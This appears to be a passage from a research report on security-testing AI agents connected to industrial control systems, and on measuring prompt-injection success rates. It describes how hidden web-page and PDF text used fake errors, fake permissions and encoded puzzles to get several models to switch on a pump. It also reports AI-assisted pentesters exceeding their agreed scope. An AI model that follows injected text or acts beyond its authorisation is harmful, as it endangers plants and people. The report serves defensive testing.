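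In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet describes a November 2025 test of this. The pseudonymous author blogs about operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes.

### From a web page to a pump

The test agent was a simple program with two built-in tools, one for fetching web pages and one for reading files. It also connected by MCP to a mock SCADA system with four values: whether a pump was running, the flow through it, the level in a tank and the state of an alarm. The model could list these values, look up their types, and read or set each one.

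The model's instructions contained two written warnings: a line in the system prompt to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and a note in the "set" tool's description that the tool controlled real industrial equipment.

The attack went like this:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page.
2. The model requests the page, and the agent fetches it and converts it to plain text. The page contains a transparent paragraph, which survives the conversion just as white text in a PDF does.
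3. The agent adds the text to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model responds with a second tool call, which sets the pump's value to "true".
5. The agent passes the call to the SCADA system without asking anyone, and the value changes.
6. The model receives the result and writes its answer to the user.

The fourth step isn't a fault in itself, because agents normally need to make one call after another. An engineer might want an agent to read a maintenance page and then check the pump against it. Ordinary code could still block writes once a web page has entered the conversation, in line with the rule David C passed on about dropping privileges, but this agent had no such check.

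One of the models ran on local hardware, so veganmosfet could print the exact input it received. Tool results appeared inside a turn labelled as the user's, with only an extra tag to mark them as coming from a tool. A format like this makes it less surprising that Ye and colleagues found that models misidentify where text comes from.

All six models in the test switched on the pump. Four open models, ranging from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters, followed the same hidden text. The text described a false error, said to be fixable by starting the pump, and ended with a made-up exchange in which the user gave permission. OpenAI's GPT-4o needed a different text, which presented writing the value as part of a game. GPT-5 took the most effort, refusing to change values without explicit permission until veganmosfet hid the request in a puzzle, encoded part of it and described the write in the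 puzzle's vocabulary.

The texts for GPT-4o and GPT-5 also claimed that this was only a demonstration. Both models acted on the attacker's claim, even though it contradicted the warning in the tool's description.

Afterwards, veganmosfet asked the models why they had acted without asking first. GPT-5 apologised, offered to switch the pump off again and suggested locking the assistant to read-only. The lock would do little unless someone changed the agent's actual permissions. Switching the pump off might also cause harm, since a sudden stop can damage some systems.

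### How far the result reaches

The test used a mock instead of a real plant. The mock only stored values, and it listed a flow of 12.4 while the pump was off. A real controller might not have started the pump, for example because a valve was closed. The test shows that the models sent the command, but not how a plant would have responded.

The agent also had no permission check, so the result says nothing about a product that reliably asks an operator before each write.

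The post also doesn't report a success rate. It gives one working text for each model, but not how many attempts failed first or how often the text worked again. Six out of six therefore means that one persistent person found a way to manipulate every model tried. An attacker who didn't know which model a plant used, or couldn't practise on it, would probably do worse. veganmosfet thought that someone with more time could craft reliable attacks even for GPT-5, but did not demonstrate this. Newer models may well resist these particular texts, as they resisted the old injections in Trajectory Labs' tests of coding agents, but the AI Now Institute's success suggests that attackers could write new ones.

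### An earlier connection to WinCC

veganmosfet's *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (2025), published in July, used an MCP server that anyone could download from GitHub. It connects assistants such as Claude Desktop to WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA system, and can both read and write its values. For the demonstration, veganmosfet connected it to an imitation of WinCC.

An engineer asks Claude to summarise a PDF that arrived by email. The visible text is a request for a salary review, but small white text on a white background contains an encoded instruction to switch on a pump. Claude Sonnet 4 summarised the letter and also wrote the pump's value.

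| | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Published MCP server for WinCC | MCP server written for the test |
| SCADA system | Imitation of WinCC | Mock with four values |
| Source of the hidden text | PDF attached to an email | Web page |
| Permission | The user had already chosen "always accept" | The agent never asked |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Six, including GPT-5 |

The July test is closer to a real installation because the connecting software and the assistant were both products that a plant could have used, but the November test covered more models. Neither test moved any equipment, and the damaged factory machines in the July post are part of a fictional scenario.

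As veganmosfet points out, the July attack didn't need all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, because it stole nothing. Testers who use the trifecta as their only checklist could therefore approve a plant assistant that a stranger can use to start machinery.

At the end of November, veganmosfet repeated the attack with an agent built in n8n, a platform for assembling automated tasks from ready-made blocks. The first attempt in *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n* (2025) used a plain command as the hidden text and failed, because the model GLM-4.6 showed the command to the user and requested approval before carrying it out. A false error message, combined with a claim that this was a test environment, then worked on most open models and GPT-4o. The version for GPT-5 used two web pages, and the first sent the agent to the second for more instructions. All of this happened within one request,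 so the user could not step in.

A tester who tried only the plain command might have reported that the product requires confirmation before acting, but whether it requested confirmation depended on the model's output. Confirmation is dependable only if the software blocks every write until a person approves it. Even then, people approve too much, as Anthropic found in its study of coding agents.

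veganmosfet's main advice is to remove every write tool from the MCP server and to disable writes in the SCADA system as well. Doing both is sensible because someone may later install a different server. For products that need to write, the n8n post recommends human approval, permission checks and keeping write tools away from untrusted input.

*AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026), a set of slides from the industrial software company AVEVA, presents ways to connect language models to control systems through MCP. Suggested uses include finding the causes of faults, updating SCADA screens and updating the configuration of individual data points. That configuration may include alarm limits, so a tester should treat permission to edit it as seriously as permission to start a pump. The slides also suggest cloning systems into sandboxes where agents can "play",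 and these would suit a penetration test too.

### The joint guidance on AI in OT

Three days after the n8n post, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The partners were the US National Security Agency and FBI, and cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They set out four principles for organisations that run critical infrastructure:

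1. **Understand AI.** Learn its risks, check how the supplier developed it and train staff, who should also keep the skills to run the plant without it.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Decide whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job, and work out how to protect the plant's data.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Decide who is responsible for what, and test the system before and after it goes into use.
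4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Monitor the system, keep people involved and plan for its failure. (The introduction words this principle differently, as "safety and security practices".)

The guidance is firmest about physical safety, saying that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

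It also describes where different kinds of AI usually belong in the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, controllers at level 1, SCADA at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps with data exported from the plant. Both of veganmosfet's agents didn't fit this pattern, because they read emails or web pages as an office assistant would but also had direct access to level 2.

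CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. One-way transfers and staging areas with audit records can help. If veganmosfet's agent had received only exported readings, the hidden text could still have made the model request a write, but the request couldn't have reached the plant. The agent could still have given an operator a false summary of those readings, so important values would still need to be checked elsewhere. The guidance suggests training staff to compare AI output with other sensors, or with what they can see and hear.

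Where AI influences control, the agencies want a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest intervention points triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state. This seems more useful than requiring approval for every action, because it saves operators' attention for important decisions. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might see that an engineer's account started a pump but not that the AI was using the account.

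Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, first with simple simulations that can be repeated quickly, then with more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI should reach the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. The guidance, which is voluntary, also recommends regular AI red teaming, but its section on testing gives no procedure for prompt injection, no number of attempts to make, and no criteria for keeping a product out of a plant.

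In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley of NIST announced in *Concept Note* (2026) that NIST was developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will cover testing and fail-safe operation. Later that month, CISA and other US government bodies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Zero trust means checking each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

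The most relevant addition for testers is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published with five other agencies in May 2026. It covers agents in general and refers readers to the OT principles. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to increase their access and independence in phases. Designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval. GLM-4.6's question about the pump would not have met that standard. The guidance also calls for penetration tests aimed specifically at how agents behave.

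An agent that reads outside email and can start pumps would be unlikely to count as low-risk. A plant that followed the May guidance would probably limit its assistant to reading for now, as veganmosfet recommends.

### Testing without endangering the plant

A penetration test of a plant assistant could injure someone, which is a more serious risk than the outage a test of an ordinary website can cause. Testers should therefore do almost all their work away from the live plant.

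Laboratory tests can still include physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in an isolated OT laboratory with moving machinery, using AI models as the attackers. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and once reached an industrial control network from a compromised outer system in just over 16 minutes. These tests measured attacks by AI rather than attacks on an AI product, but they suggest that operators may have only minutes to respond.

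Even a laboratory test can destroy equipment. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the security firm Forescout had Claude extend an attack on a physical PLC. One of the programs Claude wrote permanently destroyed the controller.

The test can move through four stages, each of which answers a different question:

| Stage | Equipment | Question |
|---|---|---|
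| Mock | Stored values, like veganmosfet's | Does hidden text make the model request a write? |
| Virtual controller | A copy of the SCADA project and PLC program on an ordinary computer | Does the control software accept the request? |
| Bench | A spare controller of the same type, wired to harmless equipment | What does the real device do, and how quickly? |
| Plant | The live system, with read-only access | Do its accounts, network routes and software versions match those in the test? |

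Before the first test attack, a process engineer lists every value the assistant can write, the worst result of writing a wrong one, and the safe state for each machine. For example, if the assistant can start a pump that fills a tank, the main danger may be an overflow, and the pump can usually stop safely at any time. Stopping isn't safe for every machine, since a cooling pump may have to keep running.

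The testers also back up the PLC program, the SCADA project, all the settings and the firmware (the permanent software inside each device). They should restore everything once before the test to check that the backups work.

Testers start with read-only access. The SCADA account refuses all writes, but the model can still call the write tool. If a prompt injection works, the log shows a refused request to start the pump. The testers can repeat each attack hundreds of times and calculate its success rate without operating any equipment. Removing the tool would also protect the pump, but the testers would not learn whether the model would have followed the injected instructions.

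The testers also need to bypass the model. In the n8n set-up, one fixed token gave access to the whole MCP server, so anyone who obtained it could have switched on the pump without a prompt injection. On the real product, the testers should send the SCADA system a write request with the assistant's credentials and confirm that the system rejects it.

If the product needs write access, testers enable writes to one value at a time on a test bench, perhaps starting with a lamp. Ordinary code between the model and the controller should enforce limits, such as refusing to start the pump when the tank is more than 80% full. Testers can check this limit by sending requests directly to that code, which gives a clearer result than waiting for the model to produce the right request.

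The safety system must work even if the model, the SCADA software and the PLC all do the wrong thing. In this example, it could be a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water gets too high. A larger plant may have separate safety controllers with their own sensors. The testers check that nothing can reach these controllers from the assistant's account or computer. Then they let the pump run on the bench to see whether the switch stops it.

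An operator who isn't running the attacks should stand beside the bench with a way to stop the equipment by hand, because closing the chat window or shutting down the agent won't stop a pump that is already running. The operator should test the manual stop before the first attack and have authority to use it without asking the testers.

The bench should look as real as possible to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and several of veganmosfet's texts worked partly by claiming the environment was a test. If the replica's pump is called "TEST_PUMP", the model might write to it more readily than it would in the plant, or behave more cautiously because it expects an evaluation. The replica should therefore use the plant's naming scheme and tool descriptions, with invented readings in place of confidential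 ones. A model may also trust a local web address more, so veganmosfet used an ordinary-looking domain name for the n8n test.

After the test, the team restores the saved programs and settings even if the equipment seems normal, then compares them with the originals. The team also deletes the test documents, tokens and conversations, along with any "always accept" choices the testers made. An operator runs the equipment by hand before anyone uses it again.

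Some faults exist only in the live plant, such as an account with more rights than its copy on the test bench. Testers can look for these by comparing the two systems' settings and trying harmless reads. They shouldn't send prompt injections to an assistant that can write to running machinery, even if they're confident it will refuse.

### Models inside devices

Some equipment contains its own model. The testing firm SCHUTZWERK (2026) notes that small language models now run on embedded devices (computers built into other equipment). According to CISA and its partners, some OT devices already come with AI, which may need an internet connection.

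Many models in controllers are small predictive ones used to detect unusual readings. They take numbers as input, so a tester would try misleading sensor values instead of prompt injection. Prompt injection could work on a language model in a machine's control panel, because it may read manuals, fault messages or the names of other devices, any of which could contain instructions.

The smallest model in veganmosfet's November test had 4 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each, or about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a fairly modest device. It was also very easy to manipulate, like the small models in the Purdue experiment. A manufacturer that chooses a small model to fit on the device should assume that injections will often work, and should limit what the model can change.

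Local models are convenient to test because testers can read the model's exact input and make as many attempts as they like, and the model won't change during the test. But anyone who buys the device gets the same advantages. An attacker can try different texts at home until one works, then use it on every device with the same model and software.

Testers should ask the manufacturer for the firmware, or extract it from a device if that is in scope. They can search it for the system prompt, passwords and keys that open the manufacturer's other systems. A key shared by every device is a serious finding, because one buyer could use it against every other customer.

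The model is usually one or more large files, and whoever can replace them can change how the device behaves without injecting anything. On a spare unit, the testers can alter a few bytes of a model file and restart the device, which should refuse to load the file. The testers should do the same with the system prompt and the tool definitions, which a manufacturer might store as plain text and forget to protect.

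Testers should also check that the device rejects updates without a valid signature and normally refuses older versions with known flaws. They can cut the power halfway through an update to see whether the device recovers. A new model can behave differently even if no other software has changed, so the manufacturer should repeat the injection tests after each model update.

Offline use keeps private data on the device and removes some routes for an attacker, but it may also remove defences. If the guardrail runs on the manufacturer's servers, the testers should unplug the network cable and see whether the device stops answering or keeps answering without the guardrail. They should also check that it keeps its logs until it reconnects. A device that never connects will get security fixes only if someone installs them by hand, so the plant needs a way to find out about new ones.

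CISA and its partners advise plant owners to make suppliers explain what AI their products contain and where the models run. They also want suppliers to warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action. The owner should be able to switch AI features off. A tester can verify this by switching the features off and checking that the machine still works and no AI service is still running.

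### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will soon require manufacturers that sell such devices in the EU to test them. It covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, but exempts some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. If a device depends on a cloud service that its manufacturer developed, the service counts as part of the product.

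Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but it doesn't specify penetration tests or how often to test. SCHUTZWERK's description is more specific than the annex, stating that the Act explicitly requires manufacturers to make security and penetration testing part of development. The manufacturer chooses suitable tests based on its own risk assessment and keeps the reports in the product's technical documentation. For most products, it can also assess its own compliance.

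Other parts of Annex I affect what the tests should cover. Products must protect their programs and settings, which would include the model files, against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions.

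It isn't clear how that applies to prompt injection, which every manufacturer knows about and none can fully fix. If an assistant can only read a pump's state, its manufacturer could argue that an injection has little practical effect. That argument would be much harder to make if the assistant could start the pump and the manufacturer relied on the model to refuse injected instructions.

As adopted in 2024, the Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The testing duty and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet these requirements only if they are substantially modified later, but the reporting duty covers them regardless. A plant that buys an assistant before 11 December 2027 should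 therefore put the tests it wants into the contract.

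## How many attempts are enough: the US agent-hijacking tests

A contract for injection tests has to state how many times the testers will try each attack, since a model may ignore an injected instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published an early measurement of this effect in January 2025. The institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026, when it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The model it tested is now two years old, so the figures are out of date, but current products raise the same counting problems.

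### Four simulated workplaces

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests. "Agent hijacking" is the institute's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The testers used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL and FIDES did well. Researchers at ETH Zurich built it to simulate an office, a travel service, the chat app Slack and a bank, along with the agent's tools in each.

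Every scenario combines a user's request, such as summarising recent email, with an attacker's task hidden in the data. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the hijacking has succeeded. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the benchmark also measures how well agents do their legitimate tasks. This matters because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

Staff at the U.S. AI Safety Institute spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious attacker goals. One goal was to make an agent with a command line on a simulated computer download and run a program from an untrusted address. The others were to make the agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalized phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The attacks often worked for all three goals. The institute published its changes as *AgentDojo-Inspect*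 so other testers can reuse them.

### Attacks written for one model

The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

The institute then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, since an attack tuned to one email might work only on that email. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

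Both tests used the same model. Like most of the 12 published defences in the October 2025 experiment, it looked fairly safe until someone adapted the attacks to it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the product. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the report states who wrote the attacks and whether they wrote them for the product being tested.

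### From one attempt to 25

The institute also examined five goals separately: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, sending out a login code, phishing the people the user would meet that day, and stealing and deleting the user's five largest files before demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. A report that gave only this average would not show that the script attack succeeded often and could enable many others, or that the file theft succeeded rarely but would do great damage.

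When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. The usual way to predict such a rise starts from *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 25, this gives about 72%. An attack that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore probably work at least once for someone who can send 25 emails.

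The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, and that they all have the same chance of success. Both assumptions roughly hold if the tester sends identical text to an unchanged product in a new conversation each time. The attempts aren't independent if the assistant remembers earlier ones or a filter blocks the sender after the first. They don't have the same chance of success if the attacker changes the wording, because some wordings work better than others.

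The formula can mislead badly when *p* is an average, as it does with CAISI's figures. With *p* = 57% and 25 attempts, it predicts success practically every time, but the testers measured 80%. Attacks must have been much less likely to succeed in some cases than in others. The figures would fit, for instance, if attacks never succeeded in a fifth of the cases and succeeded on 71% of attempts in the rest, though the real pattern was surely more complicated.

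The error is always an overestimate. Suppose one wording works 10% of the time and another never works, so the average is 5%. Over 25 attempts, the first has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has no chance. The average of those chances is 46%, but a 5% success rate would give 72%. Testers should therefore calculate a rate for each attack and goal before combining the results.

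They should also ask how many attempts the product allows. A stranger can send an email assistant a new message every day, and a dishonest customer can keep uploading invoices. If an engineer loads a supplier's data sheet once a year, the supplier gets far fewer chances, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant.

### What a clean result rules out

If 60 independent attempts all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the attack's true success rate is no higher than about 5%. An attack that worked 5% of the time would fail 60 times in a row only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

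That is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because an attacker may try more than once:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 25 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 71% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

How many attempts are enough therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Sixty may be enough for a chatbot that might say something embarrassing, but for an assistant that can start a pump, even 3,000 would be a poor substitute for removing its write permission.

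The table also assumes that attempts are independent, and testers can easily overcount independent attempts. In the test Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's automated check, 72 injections failed ten times each. If these were 720 independent attempts, the plausible success rate would be at most about 0.4%. But repeating one injection reveals little about others, so an estimate of the share of similar injections that would work rests on only 72 attempts, and its upper limit is about 4%.

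Successes can mislead in the same way. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers should group their attacks by the idea behind them, such as a false error message or an imitation of the model's reasoning, and report how many ideas they tried.

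Repeating known attacks does not show how well new ones would work. Testers could have run AgentDojo's old attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of times and become very sure of the 11% success rate, without any sign that new attacks would reach 81%.

### Newer models and the choice of denominator

Competitions produce more ideas for attacks because hundreds of people take part. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize fund. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis.

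Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the improvement from 81% is probably real, but the rates aren't directly comparable. The 81% was for the best attack once it was fully developed, while the competition's rates include attempts that participants were still refining. The competition's attacks also had to stay hidden.

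In other ways the participants had it easier than real attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing an injection, and they knew which tool call they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Even within the competition, the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one changed word counted as new. That left 271,588 attempts. Participants saw the agent's response to each and chose 67,634 to submit for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and either figure is defensible if it is clearly labelled.

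For most of the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If the participants had been running out of attacks, the success rate would have fallen. A penetration tester who is still finding new successes at the same rate on the last day should tell the client, because more time would probably have produced more.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that plans to switch to a cheaper model should therefore first test it with the attacks that worked on the old one.

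Gray Swan has kept running the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In newer results from OpenAI, a technique that imitates a model's reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 using attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them, so the improvement may be smaller against attacks that GPT-Red would not invent.

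In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If every injection had the same 2.87% chance of working, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. If a few injections always worked and the rest never did, repeating a failed one would achieve nothing, but an attacker who found one that worked could rely on it. The published percentage fits both cases, which a company would defend against differently.

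CAISI has found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, but it may not add many more comparisons soon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), from November, says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre still produces guidance, and on 24 November it requested comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different subject. For recent figures on prompt injection, buyers depend largely on model developers and the companies that test for them.

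### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these rates depend on someone or something deciding which attempts succeeded. The four common ways of deciding each lead to different errors.

Software can check the tool logs to see whether the agent made a particular call, such as a payment to the attacker's account. This was the main check in Gray Swan's competition. It gives the same answer every time, but it can miss an agent that does the same harm by another route, and it can't detect a false summary. It can also count an attack as successful when the agent requested the payment but another control blocked it. Testers should record the request and its effect separately.

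A plain search for a planted marker misses one that the model has encoded, translated or split in two. It can also report a false success, for example when the model got the value from somewhere else. When NIST tested models on hacking exercises, it found that GPT-5 had looked up one exercise's secret code in a solution posted online. Markers should therefore never be made public.

A **judging model** is a second model that reads the output and decides whether the attack succeeded. It suits harms with no fixed wording, such as the retailer's false returns policy. In the competition, a model scored the agent's answer from 0 to 10 on how well it met conditions such as hiding the attack, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7. The researchers chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the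 success rates.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes. It will report about 25 successes, of which about 20 are false. The judge also reads text that an attacker has influenced, so an injection might fool it.

**A person** can understand context and notice an unexpected kind of harm, but can't read thousands of long logs carefully. Experts can also disagree. Two who independently rated the severity of 128 findings from a test described below disagreed on 13 of them.

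A sensible approach is to let ordinary code decide whatever it can, use a judging model for the rest, and have a person read every reported success. The person should also read a random sample of the reported failures to estimate how many successes the software missed.

### Recording a finding so that others can repeat it

Many companies rent their model from a supplier that may replace it during the year. A finding recorded only as a screenshot is almost useless once the model changes, because nobody can tell whether the attack has stopped working or they are repeating it wrongly.

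The log in the plan for the email assistant covers part of what testers need to repeat a finding months later. They also need:

- the original files, since copying text out of a PDF can lose the hidden part
- the system prompt, the tool definitions and the earlier conversation
- the model's exact version and its settings, including any that control randomness or how long it reasons
- the documents in the search index and the permissions of the test account
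- the method of judging, including the judging model's version, instructions and threshold
- the number of attempts and successes, and the rule for when to stop.

A tester who stops at the first success will overstate the attack's success rate. A first success on the third attempt does not establish that the attack works a third of the time. Failed connections also need their own label, or they will be counted as attacks that the product resisted.

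After an update, the testers repeat the attack at least as many times as before. Suppose it worked in 2 of 20 attempts before the update and in none of 20 after. If the true rate were still 10%, 20 failures in a row would happen about 12% of the time, so the update may have changed nothing, and the testers need more attempts to tell. They should also write some new attacks, because the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it more resistant to the old ones but did not make it safe.

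### Automated tools and manual work

Running hundreds of repetitions requires software. Garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, sends prepared attacks and runs detectors on the answers, which makes it a quick first check. Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers combine attacks, ways of disguising them and scoring methods. It suits a tester with a particular goal and time to build the test. *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP* (Walton, 2025) recommends PyRIT for open-ended work.

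Walton wanted a tool that an ordinary web tester could use on the first day, and wrote an add-on for Burp Suite, a standard program for intercepting and changing web requests. A model on the tester's own computer reads each answer and writes the next attack, while Burp checks for a marker. The add-on failed in all seven attempts at a public game that challenges players to manipulate a chatbot, although Walton thought its suggestions were reasonable. The same model also looked for cross-site scripting, but trying a simple list of inputs could have achieved the same results much faster.

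Jannawar's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, offers a rare direct comparison with manual testing. Jannawar built three chatbots and tested them with 279 attack prompts from hacking contests, a red-teaming competition and published research. The first chatbot had basic instructions, the second had stricter instructions, and the third added document search to the strict version. A judging model, GPT-4o, labelled the answers.

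| Test of the stricter chatbot | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 34 | 16 |
| Time to the first | About 3 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Total time | About 18 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Findings the other method missed | 4 | 1 |

The software was clearly faster, and the one finding it missed is a reason to keep some manual testing. But the comparison is weak because there was only one session of each kind, and the manual tester was apparently the person who had built the chatbot and collected the prompts. The counts are also hard to reconcile. If the software found all but one of the 16 manual findings, then 19 of its 34 findings should be unique to it, not 4, unless the two rows count different things. The 34 successful prompts may also exploit only one or two weaknesses in the chatbot.

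The thesis understates two of its three headline success rates. It gives 39.8% for the basic chatbot, 13.6% for the stricter one and 20.1% for the one with document search. The first two are percentages of all 279 prompts, but 82 of those were for document search and never went to those chatbots. Jannawar calculates in an appendix that the rates for the prompts actually sent were 56.3% and 19.3%. Document search therefore seems to have made the strict chatbot only slightly weaker, a much smaller difference than the headline rates suggest.

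The thesis also reports that its judging model's verdicts matched human review on 86 of 91 answers. It claims that the model never confused success with failure, but its table includes two successes that the reviewer changed to failures. The sample had only six doubtful answers, and the model's verdict matched the reviewer's on four of them.

Jannawar's software can also evolve attacks by keeping the prompts that came closest to working, having a model rewrite them and trying again. This produced a "breakthrough" against each chatbot within five rounds. The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Each chatbot had only one run, and a breakthrough meant a high score on a formula that rewards long answers, secret-looking text and the absence of a refusal. No chatbot had first withstood the whole fixed list, although the thesis claims in places that they had.

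Any tool that sends prompts and reads answers misses the same things as a tester who only types into the chat box. It would not have found usd HeroLab's numbered chatbots or the debug interface on IBM's agent platform. Jannawar acknowledges that such a tool can't inspect training data or suppliers, and can detect only indirect signs that an agent has too much power.

### Testers who use language models

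Penetration testers now also use language models as assistants. In *Beyond Automation*, a study published in November, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect. They sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other could use no language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

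The target was an ordinary company network of web applications, a gateway and internal machines, with no AI product. The results therefore show how a model helps with conventional testing, which is part of any test of an AI product, but not whether it helps find prompt injections.

| | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
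| People who went outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 |

The assisted tester found more in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest individual score went to someone working without a model. Working alone, the same agent made 22 valid findings but never reached an internal machine, because it stayed with one web application. Assisted testers in the same position told it to move on.

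Assisted testers also searched in similar places. Of the 13 who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same application. Two unaided testers got in through the gateway, but no assisted tester did. Five testers who share a model may therefore be less independent than five who don't, just as 60 versions of one injection aren't 60 separate attacks.

The assisted group also gave experts more claims to check. They rejected 25.5% of its 411 claims, compared with about 19% of the other group's 139. Some claims named the wrong machine or reported a takeover that nobody had demonstrated. Yu and colleagues want tools to link each claim to the actions and output that support it, because the evidence for one finding was often spread across several logs.

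The overreach is the more serious problem because attacks outside the agreed scope are unauthorised. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505 actions, but most of the others in the group went outside the scope at least once. All had told the model the scope at the start. In one case, the model offered a forbidden network as one of several options, the tester picked it, and the model treated the choice as authorisation. It continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

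Yu and colleagues conclude that network controls should enforce the scope, so that a forbidden connection fails whatever the model or the tester does. In a test of a plant assistant, that means running the testers' own agent on a network with no route to the live plant.

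## Which vulnerabilities recur and how many are fixed

Testers keep finding the same few flaws in products as different as a railway's chatbot and an industrial plant's assistant. The table compares eleven cases by integration depth, from text only (1) to physical equipment (5). The last column is a judgement about what a competent web test would have found without prompt injection.

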